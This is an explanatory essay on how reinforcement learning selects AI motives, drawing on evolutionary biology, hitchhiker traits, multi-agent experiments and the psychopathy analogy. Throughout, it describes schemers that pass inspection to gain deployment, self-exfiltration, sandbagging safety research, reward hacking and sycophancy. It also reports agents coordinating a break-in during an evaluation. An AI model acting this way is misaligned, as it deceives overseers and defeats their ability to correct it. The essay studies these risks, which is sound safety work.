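AI researchers can come close to rerunning a model's development to see which motives training favors, whereas biologists cannot rerun human evolution to find out whether it favored psychopathic traits. The researchers know what the reward was, can save a copy of the model at each stage, and can retrain the same starting model under a different reward. Since late 2025, several groups have used ideas from evolutionary biology to predict which behaviors and motives training will strengthen.

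### The behavioral selection model

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Mallen and Shlegeris drew together arguments that AI safety researchers had been making for years. Their basic unit is the cognitive pattern, which is any computation inside a model that affects its actions. For example, a coding agent might contain a pattern that makes it more likely to open the test file when a test fails. A pattern has a lot of influence if removing it would greatly change the model's actions in many situations. Reinforcement learning strengthens the computations that contributed to high-scoring actions, so a pattern gains influence when the behavior it causes earns reward. They define a pattern's fitness as the degree to which its behavior causes training to keep it.

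Motives are one kind of cognitive pattern. A model has a motive for some outcome if it tends to choose actions that it expects to bring that outcome about. This definition describes only what the model does, so it doesn't require a stored goal or a plan for the future. It covers even a tendency to close every bracket in a program, so a single model can have many motives.

Mallen and Shlegeris predict a model's motives from each motive's fitness and from "implicit priors", a catch-all for the reasons other than reward that a model might acquire a motive. They compare this to Bayesian reasoning, in which a conclusion depends on both new evidence and how plausible the conclusion was beforehand.

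### From an action to lasting influence

To work out how fit a motive is, they draw a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. Their example is a coding agent that earns reward in two ways on each task: credit for every test its program passes, and a score from a reward model, a second network that rates answers.

The arrows begin at the agent's actions, which affect how many tests pass and how highly the reward model rates the result. These two scores add up to the reward, which determines how strongly the training algorithm reinforces the patterns behind the actions. This reinforcement determines which patterns still have influence in deployment. That influence has further effects, possibly including long-term power.

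A researcher can place any motive on this graph and ask whether pursuing it would increase that motive's influence. A motive to pass correct tests does well, but some tests contain mistakes, so an agent that also passes the mistaken tests and produces what the reward model scores highly will score higher overall.

A motive can be fit even if the thing it aims at has no effect on training, depending on what the agent is able to do. Suppose the developers keep a log of every reward, the training algorithm never reads the log, and the agent's motive is to make the logged number high. If the agent can edit the log, it will, and training won't reinforce the motive, because the real reward hasn't changed. If it can't edit the log, its best option is to pass tests, which raises both the logged number and the real reward, so training strengthens the motive.

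### Fitness-seekers, schemers and bundles

On this graph, three kinds of motive can earn the maximum. One is the fitness-seeker, which pursues its own selection or something that closely causes it. The best-known example is the reward-seeker, which chooses actions because it expects them to score well, but Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that other fitness-seekers are just as plausible. An influence-seeker, for example, pursues continued influence over the model's behavior, and will give up reward now if high reward would lead developers to remove it.

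Another variant comes from the way reinforcement learning assigns credit. In the basic method, the algorithm reinforces each action according to its return, the sum of the rewards that follow it:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the next one, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. Developers of language models usually give one reward at the end of a task. Without discounting, every action then has the same return, so a model that pursues the return on each action behaves the same as one that pursues the reward for the whole task. The two behave differently if developers reward steps separately. Redwood Research suggests that a model that pursues the return on each action might be safer, since few harmful plans can be carried out in a single action.

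A schemer seeks selection as a means to some further goal. The standard example is a model whose ultimate goal is to produce as many paperclips as possible. It needs power to do that, influence in deployment to get power, and reward to keep its influence. Almost any long-term goal would lead to the same behavior in training. But schemers also have reasons to do things that training punishes, such as copying themselves to an outside computer or deliberately doing poor safety research. They are less than perfectly fit because they can mistake a staged opportunity to do such things for a real one and reveal themselves.

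The third kind is a bundle of narrow motives, which Mallen and Shlegeris call a kludge. The agent might have one motive that applies when there are tests to pass and another that applies when only the reward model is scoring. Together they cover the training tasks, though neither would alone. The bundle may also include fixed rules or habits that involve no goal. Bundles are plausible if developers use only a few reward functions, because one motive for each is then enough. They do worse when there are many unfamiliar tasks, because training reinforces a narrow motive only where it applies and a general one almost everywhere.

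All of these motives can produce the same behavior in training. Developers can distinguish some of them by truthfully offering the model a high reward for doing something harmful or useless.

| Motive | What the model pursues | Expected response to an honest test | Expected behavior in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A high score on the current task | Takes the reward | Acts as though training might still be going on |
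| Influence-seeking | Continued influence over the model's behavior | Declines, to avoid removal | Behaves so that people keep using the model |
| Scheming | A long-term goal that requires power | Declines, to protect its chance of deployment | Tries to gain power |
| Bundle of narrow motives | Different things in different situations | Depends on the bundle | Depends on the bundle, and may closely resemble training |

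The test works only if the model believes the offer. If developers then train the model on its responses, it may learn to distrust such offers, and later tests will reveal less.

### Why the intended motive can lose

Suppose developers want a coding agent to follow instructions, but on some tasks it can get more reward by ignoring them. Training on those tasks favors some other motive. The developers can try to fix the reward, which gets harder as tasks become more difficult to check. They can also change the instructions so that the training prompt explicitly permits the agent to exploit the tests. Exploiting them then no longer conflicts with following instructions. Researchers call this inoculation prompting.

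A motive that earns less than the maximum reward can still survive training, because developers stop training long before behavior is perfect. A model might also learn a few unintended habits for the cases where following instructions earns little reward, and act on the intended motive in the rest.

Even when the reward is flawed, training may change an agent's beliefs rather than its motives. For example, a well-meaning agent might refuse to hard-code the wrong answer that a mistaken test expects, and lose reward for it. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that training might then teach the agent the false belief that developers want hard-coded answers, without changing its motive. Telling this agent the truth would stop it from hard-coding answers, but wouldn't stop an agent that had learned to pursue test scores.

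Developers also select for motives when they inspect a model before release and retrain it if they dislike what they find. This selects against open reward-seekers, which an honest test should expose, and ideally favors the intended motive. It can also favor influence-seekers and schemers, because their goals depend on deployment, which gives them a reason to pass inspection. According to Redwood Research, a company racing its competitors must then either release a visibly misaligned model, train away the warning signs and perhaps make the model's faults harder to detect, or fall behind.

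Training can also select for good conduct. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to reward beneficial traits. The model improved on dozens of tests of aligned behavior, including some in areas this training had not covered, and the gains persisted when people tried to provoke it into behaving badly. This is evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't have to push models away from what developers intend. The motive behind the improvement is still unclear, because a model that had become better at recognizing what graders approve of might also improve across many tests.

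### Why the starting point matters

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does at least occasionally. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that many current models finish training without learning some forms of cheating that would have been rewarded, because they never tried them.

In July 2026 Geodesic, an AI safety research group, used a small simulation to show how much starting tendencies can matter. The simulated model can attempt a task honestly, cheat, or fail. It can solve 80 percent of tasks honestly, so an honest attempt earns 0.8 on average, while cheating always earns 1 and failure earns 0. Each training step changes the model's tendency toward an action in proportion to how often the model takes that action multiplied by how far the action's reward exceeds the current average.

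Suppose the model starts out making honest attempts 48 percent of the time, cheating 2 percent of the time and failing 50 percent of the time. The average reward is 0.404. The push toward honesty is 0.48 × (0.8 − 0.404), or about 0.19, and the push toward cheating is 0.02 × (1 − 0.404), or about 0.012. Honesty gets roughly sixteen times the reinforcement, although it earns a lower reward (0.8 rather than 1), because the model does it 24 times as often.

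But that advantage is gone once the model has stopped failing and makes honest attempts 98 percent of the time. The average reward is then 0.804, and an honest attempt scores slightly less, so training begins to weaken honesty and strengthen cheating. With enough further training, cheating becomes the dominant behavior. In this setup, a good starting point delays that outcome, and whether the delay is long enough depends on when the developers stop training.

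If two actions earn the same reward, the more common one keeps becoming more common relative to the other. Geodesic calls this a rich-get-richer dynamic. Chance matters too, because real training estimates each update from a limited number of attempts. In the simulations, runs with identical starting points sometimes ended with different behavior because of what the model happened to try in the first few steps.

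These simulations involve three actions and one task, far fewer than a language model faces. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) provides evidence from larger models by comparing them before and after reinforcement learning. Its predictions are based on how common a behavior was at the start and how much the reward favored it. They use the replicator equation from evolutionary biology, in which a type's share of the population grows at a rate proportional to how far its payoff exceeds the average. With a single constant fitted to one training run, the predicted reward gains in 318 runs had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains.

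The two approaches give different results when two behaviors are equally rewarded. Under the replicator equation, the behaviors keep their original ratio, so a 60–40 split stays at 60–40, while in Geodesic's simulation it moves toward 100–0. In both cases, the reward alone does not determine the outcome. The Beam result concerns rewards that researchers could measure, so it is better evidence for selection on behavior than for selection on the motives behind it.

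Arguments about which hidden motives are more likely to begin with are much more speculative. Mallen and Shlegeris note that there are a vast number of possible long-term goals and nearly all of them would make a model scheme, which favors schemers if training picks among motives more or less at random. On the other hand, a reward-seeker doesn't have to reason from a distant goal back to the present reward, as a schemer does. A schemer that never uses its distant goal in training might lose it and become an ordinary reward-seeker. A model acting on narrow habits needs even less reasoning. The motives developers intend may also have an advantage, because developers describe them in detail and a model has read a great deal about people who have them. Nobody has good estimates of how much weight to give any of these arguments.

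### The Price equation

In 1970 the geneticist George Price published an equation for how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived the same equation for language models. They treat each possible output to each prompt as a member of a population, and training changes how common each member is.

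Give every output a score, s, for how much of some trait it shows. Let w be the output's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The average trait level before the step is E[s], where E means the average over the model's outputs, weighted by their original probabilities. If the scores change by Δs during the step, the new average is E[w(s + Δs)]. The change in the trait, ΔT, is therefore:

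ΔT = E[w·s] − E[s] + E[w·Δs]

Probabilities add up to 1 both before and after the step, so the average of w is also 1. This makes E[w·s] − E[s] the covariance of w and s, a measure of how far they rise and fall together:

ΔT = Cov(w, s) + E[w·Δs]

The covariance is the selection term. It is positive when outputs with more of the trait become more probable. The second term, transmission, covers changes in the outputs' own trait scores.

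For example, suppose 20 percent of a model's outputs flatter the user, and these outputs score 1 while the rest score 0. A training step multiplies the probability of each flattering output by 1.5 and of every other output by 0.875. The flattering share is now 0.20 × 1.5 = 0.30, and the share of other outputs is 0.80 × 0.875 = 0.70. The covariance is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10, which equals the rise in flattery from 20 to 30 percent. The transmission term is zero because a flattering output is still flattering after the step.

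When an output either has a trait or lacks it, the covariance equals p(1 − p)(w₁ − w₀), where p is the trait's starting share, w₁ is the multiplier for outputs with the trait, and w₀ is the multiplier for the others. In the example, this gives 0.20 × 0.80 × 0.625 = 0.10, as before. With the same gap between multipliers, a trait present in one output in a thousand would rise by only about 0.06 percentage points in one step, and an absent trait would not rise.

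Transmission matters for traits that researchers measure inside the model. Suppose they score flattery by the strength of an internal signal, and the training step weakens that signal from 1 to 0.9 in every flattering output. The transmission term is then 0.30 × (−0.1) = −0.03, so the measured trait rises to only 27 percent, even though the model flatters in 30 percent of its outputs.

The equation is an identity, so it holds for any change in any population. Using it requires w, which is known only after the training step has happened. Soubki and colleagues therefore present it as a way to account for changes between saved copies of a model, and say that forecasting would need further assumptions. The replicator equation makes one such assumption by tying the multipliers to reward.

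### Hitchhiker traits

A hitchhiker trait spreads because it accompanies rewarded outputs, even though the reward does not target it. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes solely for tameness. Within a few generations, many of the foxes also had floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats.

Soubki and colleagues first reproduced the effect in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Reward depended on an answer's hidden quality. They added a trait that had no effect on reward. The trait became more frequent in versions where it was more common among good answers, and less frequent in versions where it was more common among bad ones.

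They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. In five versions of the experiment, each prompt included a hint that another person had suggested a certain answer, and the hints were right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time. A sixth version had no hints. The model earned reward only for correct answers, whether or not it agreed with the hint. They trained three models in each version, each for 100 updates.

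To test for sycophancy, defined here as deferring to a user's suggestion, the researchers gave each model 512 questions twice, each time with a different wrong hint. They measured how much more often the model chose a wrong answer when the hint suggested it than when the hint suggested the other wrong answer. One of the three models trained with hints that were right 50 percent of the time ended up following almost every wrong hint, as did two of three at 75 percent and two of three at 90 percent. The effect ended near zero in models trained with hints that were right 10 or 25 percent of the time. Models trained without hints learned the arithmetic and got 99 percent of the questions right when given no hint.

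The reward in this experiment was sound, since wrong answers never earned it. The problem came from the training questions, where following the hint often led to the correct answer, much as running to the right led to the coin in the coin game.

Whether sycophancy was a passenger here depends on whether the trait is defined as following hints in general or following wrong hints in particular. The training questions had four options, so a model that guesses at random earns reward a quarter of the time. Copying a hint that is right half the time doubles that. Copying beats guessing only when the hints are more than 25 percent accurate, and sycophancy appeared in exactly those conditions. For a model that could not yet do the arithmetic, following hints increased reward. Following wrong hints never earned reward, and it spread only because the model did not distinguish them from right ones.

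Biologists can sometimes settle such cases by changing only the trait in question. In 1982 Malte Andersson shortened the tails of some male widowbirds and lengthened others by gluing on feathers. The males with lengthened tails attracted more mates, which suggests that the tail itself increased mating success. Soubki and colleagues introduce hitchhiking with the widowbird's tail, but on this evidence the fox's floppy ears are a better example. A similar test for AI would alter only the trait in a set of outputs and check whether their reward changes.

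In the arithmetic experiment, the equation's estimate of the change in sycophancy came within 0.016 of the measured change, on a scale where 1 means complete deference. Another experiment tracked 15 internal features of a larger model over 20 training steps on word problems. Features that accompanied correct answers at the start generally grew stronger, those that accompanied wrong answers weakened, and neutral ones stayed about the same overall. The estimated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98. Because the equation must hold, the close match mainly shows that a limited sample of outputs is enough to apply it accurately. The researchers had also frozen the part of the network where they took the measurements, which set the transmission term to zero. Developers would rarely want to do this when training a commercial model.

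### When training favors reward-seeking

A model can earn a high reward without any concept of reward, by learning what works on each type of task. *Physics of RL*, a theoretical post from March 2026, examines when training should favor reasoning about the grader instead. It divides all attempts at a task into those where the model reasons about what will score well and acts on the answer, and those where it uses skills specific to the task. Either approach can eventually reach a perfect score.

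Three factors then decide which approach wins. Reward-seeking has an advantage if it works better at the start, which the post calls a skill gap. It can also win by improving faster with practice. The third factor is transfer, the extent to which practice on one type of task improves performance on others.

Transfer is what makes variety important. Suppose that, on a single type of task, task-specific skill improves at a rate of 1 and reward-seeking skill at a rate of 0.5. Suppose also that practice on any other type of task is worth 1 percent as much as direct practice for the specific skill, and 10 percent as much for reward-seeking. With 100 additional task types, the rates become 1 × (1 + 100 × 0.01) = 2 and 0.5 × (1 + 100 × 0.10) = 5.5. The slower skill has become the faster one. (These values are invented to show the mechanism.)

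In the simulations, training on enough types of task could make reward-seeking dominant even when it was very rare at the start. The rarer it was, the more types of task this took, and the relationship was nearly linear on a log-log plot. The result held when tasks differed in difficulty and similarity, as long as reward-seeking brought some advantage on average and transferred at least as well as the specific skills.

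The argument depends mostly on those conditions. Arithmetic, which has nothing to do with reward-seeking, also transfers widely, as a commenter on the post observed. The model assumes that learning a task directly does not improve reward-seeking on it, which the post calls unrealistic. It also forces every attempt into one of two categories. *Physics of RL* proposes testing the theory on language models in which researchers have deliberately created a skill gap, first on single tasks and then on larger and larger sets of tasks.

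The assumption that both skills improve with practice may not hold for real models. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that the success rate of each reasoning pattern stays fairly stable during reinforcement learning, and that models improve mostly by using the better patterns more often. If that also applies to reasoning about graders, the size of the initial skill gap would matter more than the speed of learning.

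In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced a broader framework, trait selection decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It quantitatively describes the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They checked it on several training pipelines and models. They want developers to be able to identify and change the pressure that is spreading a trait, because a developer who sees only the trait can do little but penalize it. A July 2026 paper listed in Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* found that production reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking. That fits the argument in *Physics of RL*, but it doesn't by itself show that variety was the cause.

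Reward-seeking need not lead to bad behavior. According to *Physics of RL*, a model that based its actions on what a good grader would reward might behave well in unfamiliar situations, while one that treated reward as a means to something else might not.

### Good behavior with more than one explanation

Geodesic extended its simulation from actions to the motives behind them. The simulated model has three internal patterns. One usually fails at the task, and the other two succeed equally often in training. One of the successful patterns also works outside training, but the other usually doesn't. The researchers ran the simulation several times, changing only the initial balance between these two patterns. The runs looked identical throughout training, but only the run that began with more of the reliable pattern behaved well outside it.

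The reward depended only on actions, so it could not separate the two patterns. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, draws the lesson from models of this kind that developers should ask whether a change to training affects an AI's actions or its motives, and should be modest about predicting the effect on motives.

A coding agent that passes all its tests could therefore have acquired its motives in several ways. Training may have strengthened a strategy that earns reward, such as pursuing high scores. It may have strengthened a by-product, such as a habit that often appeared alongside correct programs. The agent may also have traits from pretraining that did not affect reward and so remained about as common as before. Such a trait can cause harm on a task that the developers did not include, even if it was harmless on every training task.

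Retraining from an early copy of the model can help distinguish selected strategies, by-products and leftovers. If developers stop rewarding a trick and reward something better instead, a selected strategy should decline. A by-product should decline when they break its association with success, for example by making hints wrong more often. A leftover should stay near its original level in both cases. But this method has trouble distinguishing planned strategies, because a reward-seeker and a schemer would both adjust to the new reward and could behave the same way throughout training.

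The selection models also leave out influences that may grow stronger. Mallen and Shlegeris mention shared memory, where one copy of a model can leave notes that change how later copies behave, spreading ideas without changing the weights. They also allow that advanced systems may develop new goals through long reflection, as people do. In those cases, even a complete record of what training rewarded would not explain the model's motives.

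## How far does the comparison with psychopathy carry over to AI?

Journalists have called AI systems psychopaths for years, usually because the systems can talk fluently about feelings they show no sign of having. Cooperman (2026), in *Time to Turn Psychopathy Over to AI?*, compared psychopaths with models that turn malicious after training on a little bad data, but admitted that she was forcing the analogy. Such comparisons are about character, and an AI system could resemble a psychopath in character without sharing any of the trait's origins. The dispute over whether psychopathy is a disorder is about those origins, meaning what produced the trait and what has kept it going.

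### What carries over

Selection acts on behavior in both people and AI models. Callousness affects how many descendants a person leaves only through what the person does, and a motive affects an AI model's reward only through the model's actions. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes this process with a mathematical model of AI agents that multiply when they succeed and disappear when they fail. In this model, if an environment rewards only finished tasks, agents that always pursue the task spread, whatever objectives their designers gave them.

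Exploiting others can also benefit an AI, as faking tests benefited the coding agent. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by exploiting the others but all do badly if everyone exploits. The models consistently chose exploitation when they played a game only once.

A trait can be harmful without being a defect, in people or in machines. There is better evidence of selection in AI, because developers can observe a reward strengthening a behavior, while nobody has shown that natural selection favored psychopathy. The comparison with psychopathy can therefore suggest hypotheses about AI, but it is not evidence for them.

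### Does misbehavior pay better when it is rare?

The adaptation account of psychopathy depends on cheats being rare. Ordinary training of a single model has no equivalent condition, because a grader gives a faked test the same score whether no other model fakes tests or all of them do. This is an inference from how training works, not an experimental finding. Within one model, being common may even help a behavior. In Geodesic's simulation, the more common of two equally rewarded actions crowded out the other.

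*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reinforcement learning, which changes how often one agent takes each action, from natural selection, which changes how common each strategy is in a population. Similar equations can describe both. Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if a few mutants with a different strategy cannot invade a population that uses it. On the adaptation account, psychopaths are mutants that can invade a population of cooperators but cannot take it over. AI systems could be in the same position only if many agents interacted and each one's payoff depended on what the others did.

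Several groups have built such populations out of language models. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who each chose a model and told it to be selfish or public-spirited. The models wrote strategies for repeated games, and users tended to copy the choices of users who had earned more. In larger groups, selfish models became dominant and total earnings fell.

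One of their games shows why the selfish assistants did not stay rare. Each of n players either keeps one unit or contributes it to a pool, which is doubled and shared equally. A player who keeps the unit gains 1 but receives 2/n less from the pool, a net gain of 0.5 in a group of four and about 0.97 in a group of 64. That gain is the same however many others contribute, so exploitation is just as advantageous when it is common.

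A second game does make the payoff depend on the others. Players avert a disaster if at least half of them give up one unit, and everyone then receives a benefit, k. In a group of four, contributing pays only if exactly one of the other three contributes. If a share x of the population always contributes and the rest never do, the average gain from contributing in one round is:

3k·x(1 − x)² − 1

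With k = 2, as in the experiment, this is negative for every x, so free-riders take over. With k = 3, a population that starts with more than about 16 percent contributors would settle at about 55 percent contributors and 45 percent free-riders. Willis and colleagues did not test k = 3, and their assistants could also react to earlier rounds, so these figures are only an inference from their payoff formula. They suggest that frequency dependence among AI agents is possible but depends on the stakes, and that the stable share of exploiters need not be small.

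In other experiments, exploitation was a losing strategy even when it was rare. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) had agents with neutral, deceptive and benevolent personas play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Against a benevolent opponent, a deceptive agent averaged 1.63 points per round and a benevolent one 1.90. The deceptive persona scored lowest against every type of opponent, so a lone deceiver would be at a disadvantage from the start. This may reflect how poorly these agents deceived more than it reflects deception in general. In one of the games in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), agents told simply to maximize their own payoff did better under selection than either cooperative or deceptive ones.

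The outcome also depends on the starting population and the rules. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), one population started with eight aggressive players and only a few others, and it became entirely aggressive. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found that a bias toward cooperation survived selection in a population of twelve. Tewolde and colleagues found more cooperation under selection when players could sign contracts or delegate their choice to a mediator. None of these results shows a stable, exploitative minority like the one the theory of psychopathy describes.

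Some of the changes may not come from selection. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) points out that when language models rewrite strategies for the next generation, the rewriting itself may push the strategies in one direction, so its experiment includes a version without selection. The experiment also hides the market's rules from the agents, so that a strategy can spread only because it is profitable, not because an agent planned it.

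Developers could also give rare faults an advantage, since they are likely to look hardest for the faults that users report most. This is also an inference that no study supports. Suppose a trick raises a model's reward by V, and developers impose an average penalty of pC, where p is the share of outputs in which the trick appears. The net advantage is V − pC, which reaches zero at p = V/C, the same balance point as in the hawk-dove model. The trick would spread while rare and decline once it was common enough to attract attention. A fault that earns no reward would persist if unnoticed, but it would not spread. Developers who discover the trick can also correct the grader, which removes V and, with it, the balance point.

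### One model, many copies

About one person in a hundred meets the threshold for psychopathy, and the other ninety-nine have different genes and histories. A company, by contrast, can run millions of copies of one AI model at once, all with identical weights. Forethought's *The importance of AI character* compares AI companies to a recruiter choosing the personality of humanity's whole future workforce, and notes that small effects add up over hundreds of millions of interactions.

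Every copy of a model can have a disposition even though the behavior it causes is rare. If a model deceives users once in a million conversations, 200 million conversations will contain about 200 deceptions. Every copy has the same disposition to deceive, so there is no small group of bad copies to remove.

Copies of a model with the same weights can still act differently, because each copy sees different inputs and chance affects its outputs. But a fault shared by many agents can show up in a large fraction of them at once. Brennan and colleagues describe an OpenAI evaluation in the summer of 2026 in which roughly 1,200 agents each received a cybersecurity task. The agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Others refused or held back. The case doesn't show where the behavior came from, but more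 than half of the agents joined in, so the participants weren't a rare type hidden among honest agents.

*Alignment by Socialization* presents a mathematical model of a lineage, meaning all the copies of one agent, over a series of generations. Each copy either completes its task or obeys a rule of conduct that conflicts with the task. The environment then rewards one of the two actions, the same one for every copy, so they share the risk. Each copy that took the rewarded action leaves m copies in the next generation, and the rest leave none.

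Each copy survives or disappears because of its own action, so the whole lineage dies out only if every copy made the same wrong choice. Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80 percent of generations and conduct in 20 percent. With m = 2, the lineage grows as follows:

| Share of copies choosing the task | Growth when the task pays | Growth when conduct pays | Long-run growth per generation |
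|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | × 2.0 | × 0 | Extinction |
| 95 percent | × 1.9 | × 0.1 | × 1.05 |
| 80 percent | × 1.6 | × 0.4 | × 1.21 |
| 50 percent | × 1.0 | × 1.0 | × 1.00 |

If p is the probability that the environment rewards the task and f is the share of copies choosing it, the average logarithm of growth is:

log m + p·log f + (1 − p)·log(1 − f)

The lineage grows fastest when the share of its copies that choose the task (f) equals the probability that the task is rewarded (p), here 80 percent. A single copy that chooses the task with that probability succeeds only 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 80 percent if it always chose the task. If each copy faced an independent risk, the lineage would grow fastest by always choosing the task. If all copies share the same risk in half of the generations, the best share is 88 percent.

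The number of copies that choose an action has no effect on which action the environment rewards, so a minority behavior gains no advantage from being rare. The behavior persists in the lineage as insurance, much as an investor spreads money over several assets. By the same mathematics, if people rewarded breaking a rule in 5 percent of generations, the fastest-growing lineage would break it 5 percent of the time. A low, steady rate of misconduct is therefore not enough to show frequency dependence.

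Brennan and colleagues tested related ideas on small neural networks, and they caution that the results don't establish that deployed language models work by the same mechanisms. They also consider deployments that a single violation can end. A developer might withdraw every copy of a model after one serious incident, including the copies that behaved well. In such cases a hard prohibition can work better than a learned balance, although a mistaken prohibition has drawbacks too.

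### Differences from the human case

Psychopathy can be a dysfunction only if the mind is failing to do what natural selection shaped it to do, whereas an AI system can also malfunction by failing to do what its designers intended. But designers don't have an intention for every situation, and where they have none, we can't use this second standard to judge whether the system is malfunctioning.

People can also inspect and change the selection pressures that shape an AI system. In the lineage model, rewards for appropriate conduct teach an agent when to put a rule ahead of its task, but later training that rewards only the task reverses this learning. A full reversal takes longer if the agent has had more experience with the earlier rewards. Developers can therefore repair a disposition by changing the environment, but they can also undo good training by accident.

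Another difference is that AI has no healthy population to serve as a baseline. Researchers can compare psychopathic people with ordinary ones to see which group shows signs of disturbed development. But an earlier version of a model may lack the skills to misbehave, and a rival company's model may share the same faults because it may have learned from similar data and graders. People are a poor baseline too, because they develop so differently from AI models. This suggests that someone must choose a standard of comparison before calling a model abnormal.

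### Amoral yet rational

*"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*, by the legal scholar Elina Nerantzi (2025), defends a limited version of the popular comparison. Nerantzi compares the subclinical psychopath with the "rational agent" of computer science textbooks. The subclinical psychopath scores high on the cold and manipulative traits of Factor 1 but only mildly on the impulsive, antisocial traits of Factor 2, and can hold down a good job and plan ahead. The rational agent picks whatever action best achieves its given goal. Both can choose effective means to an end, and both lack moral emotions such as guilt and compassion. A rational agent given the goal of winning at chess, for example, might blackmail its opponent.

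Nerantzi herself lists differences between psychopaths and AI systems. Psychopaths are conscious human beings, while there is not enough evidence that AI systems are conscious or can feel anything. AI agents also don't choose or reconsider their own goals the way people can. The absence of moral emotions has a different cause too, because a psychopath belongs to a species capable of guilt, while an AI system without feelings never had that capacity.

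If humans evolved a mechanism for guilt that doesn't work in psychopaths, psychopathy may involve a malfunction, but an AI system that never had such a mechanism can't have a broken one. This inference goes beyond Nerantzi's paper, which is mainly about criminal responsibility. She argues that people who excuse AI systems for lacking moral emotions have a reason to excuse psychopaths too, though courts now hold psychopaths responsible. Conversely, people who accept that psychopaths are responsible can't rule out responsible AI on this ground alone.

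Critics can question both sides of Nerantzi's comparison. The philosopher Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, whom Cooperman quotes, says that people diagnosed with psychopathy perform just like others in empathy experiments. Nerantzi cites research on a brain circuit for moral feeling, but later reviews of the regions involved found mostly null results. On the AI side, today's language models learned much of their behavior from human writing and may act on many narrow motives, so the textbook model of an agent with a single goal may not fit them well.

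### Would future AI lack social drives?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) that artificial superintelligence will be ruthless unless someone invents a way to prevent it. Such AI would be far more capable than people and doesn't exist yet. He thinks an AI can realistically accomplish very difficult things in only two ways, by imitating people who already know how or by searching for whatever actions will bring about an outcome it wants.

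Byrnes thinks today's language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitating people, and since people are mostly not ruthless, neither are the models. But reinforcement learning and planning algorithms search for any action that works. In his example, such a system turns "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". Evolution gave humans social instincts that restrain this tendency, but nobody knows how to give an AI equivalent ones. He expects superintelligence to need reinforcement learning and planning because it would have to keep inventing new fields of knowledge, with no human examples to copy. On this view, a working system would be ruthless by default, and ruthlessness could persist without being rare.

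The argument depends on whether good character can last through that much learning. One commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* thought it more than 50 percent likely that character training, repeated as a system learns, would keep it decent. Byrnes replied that such training relies on what a model absorbed from human text, which enough new learning would dilute. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that a model trained to superintelligence would also have to extrapolate how a superintelligent version of its character behaves, because its training data contains no examples.

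Another commenter proposed letting equally capable AIs judge each other's conduct, just as other people's opinions helped make humans kind. Byrnes doubts this would select for real kindness. He imagines a person who cares only about having as many grandchildren as possible. That person can act kindly whenever it helps, so a truly kind person has no advantage over them. He suggests that humans evolved real affection anyway because evolution couldn't build such a single-minded desire into the brain, and because people aren't good enough at long-term planning to benefit from it. He doesn't expect either limit to protect against a very capable AI. But he assumes that nobody can read the AI's motives. If developers could, they might be able to reward real honesty over strategic honesty.

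AI might also be safe without human-like drives. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* compares AI motives to image classifiers, which make mistakes no person would make but can still be reliable enough to use. An AI with a complicated mix of alien motives might likewise behave well in unfamiliar situations. The comparison shows that this is possible, but it offers little reassurance about an agent that chooses actions to achieve its goals, because a classifier doesn't do that.

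Byrnes has since looked for human drives that programmers might copy. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he considers rewarding an AI for other people's happiness and for their approval. Rewarding happiness alone might lead the AI to keep everyone drugged and blissful. Rewarding approval might encourage honesty and respect for people's wishes, but Byrnes worries that much human honesty depends on at least a small chance of getting caught, which a superintelligence might not face. He also notes, however, that people take pride in their virtues even when nobody is watching. He suggests that if human honesty does need an occasional risk of getting caught, researchers could find out why and perhaps build an AI without that weakness.

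## Are AI errors random or aimed at a goal?

Byrnes's forecast of ruthless AI assumes that a very capable system will pursue its goals consistently, including goals it shouldn't have. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) question that assumption in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellows program. They tested whether failing AI models make the same mistake every time, as a system with the wrong goal might, or a different mistake each time. They found that errors become less consistent the longer a model works on a problem. The finding has held up fairly well, but critics dispute what it implies about goals.

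The hypothesis came from a small survey by one of the study's co-authors, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who recruited fourteen acquaintances with backgrounds in neuroscience and machine learning. Some of them listed 60 AI models, organisms, famous people and institutions. One group then ranked the list by intelligence and another by coherence, meaning roughly how well each entity's behavior fits the pursuit of a consistent set of goals. Among living creatures, AI models and organizations alike, those ranked smarter tended to be ranked less coherent. But the raters disagreed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein warned that purposeful actions can look incoherent to people who don't understand them. Crows, for example, may be as coherent as sea anemones and only seem less so because people understand less of what they do.

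### Bias and variance

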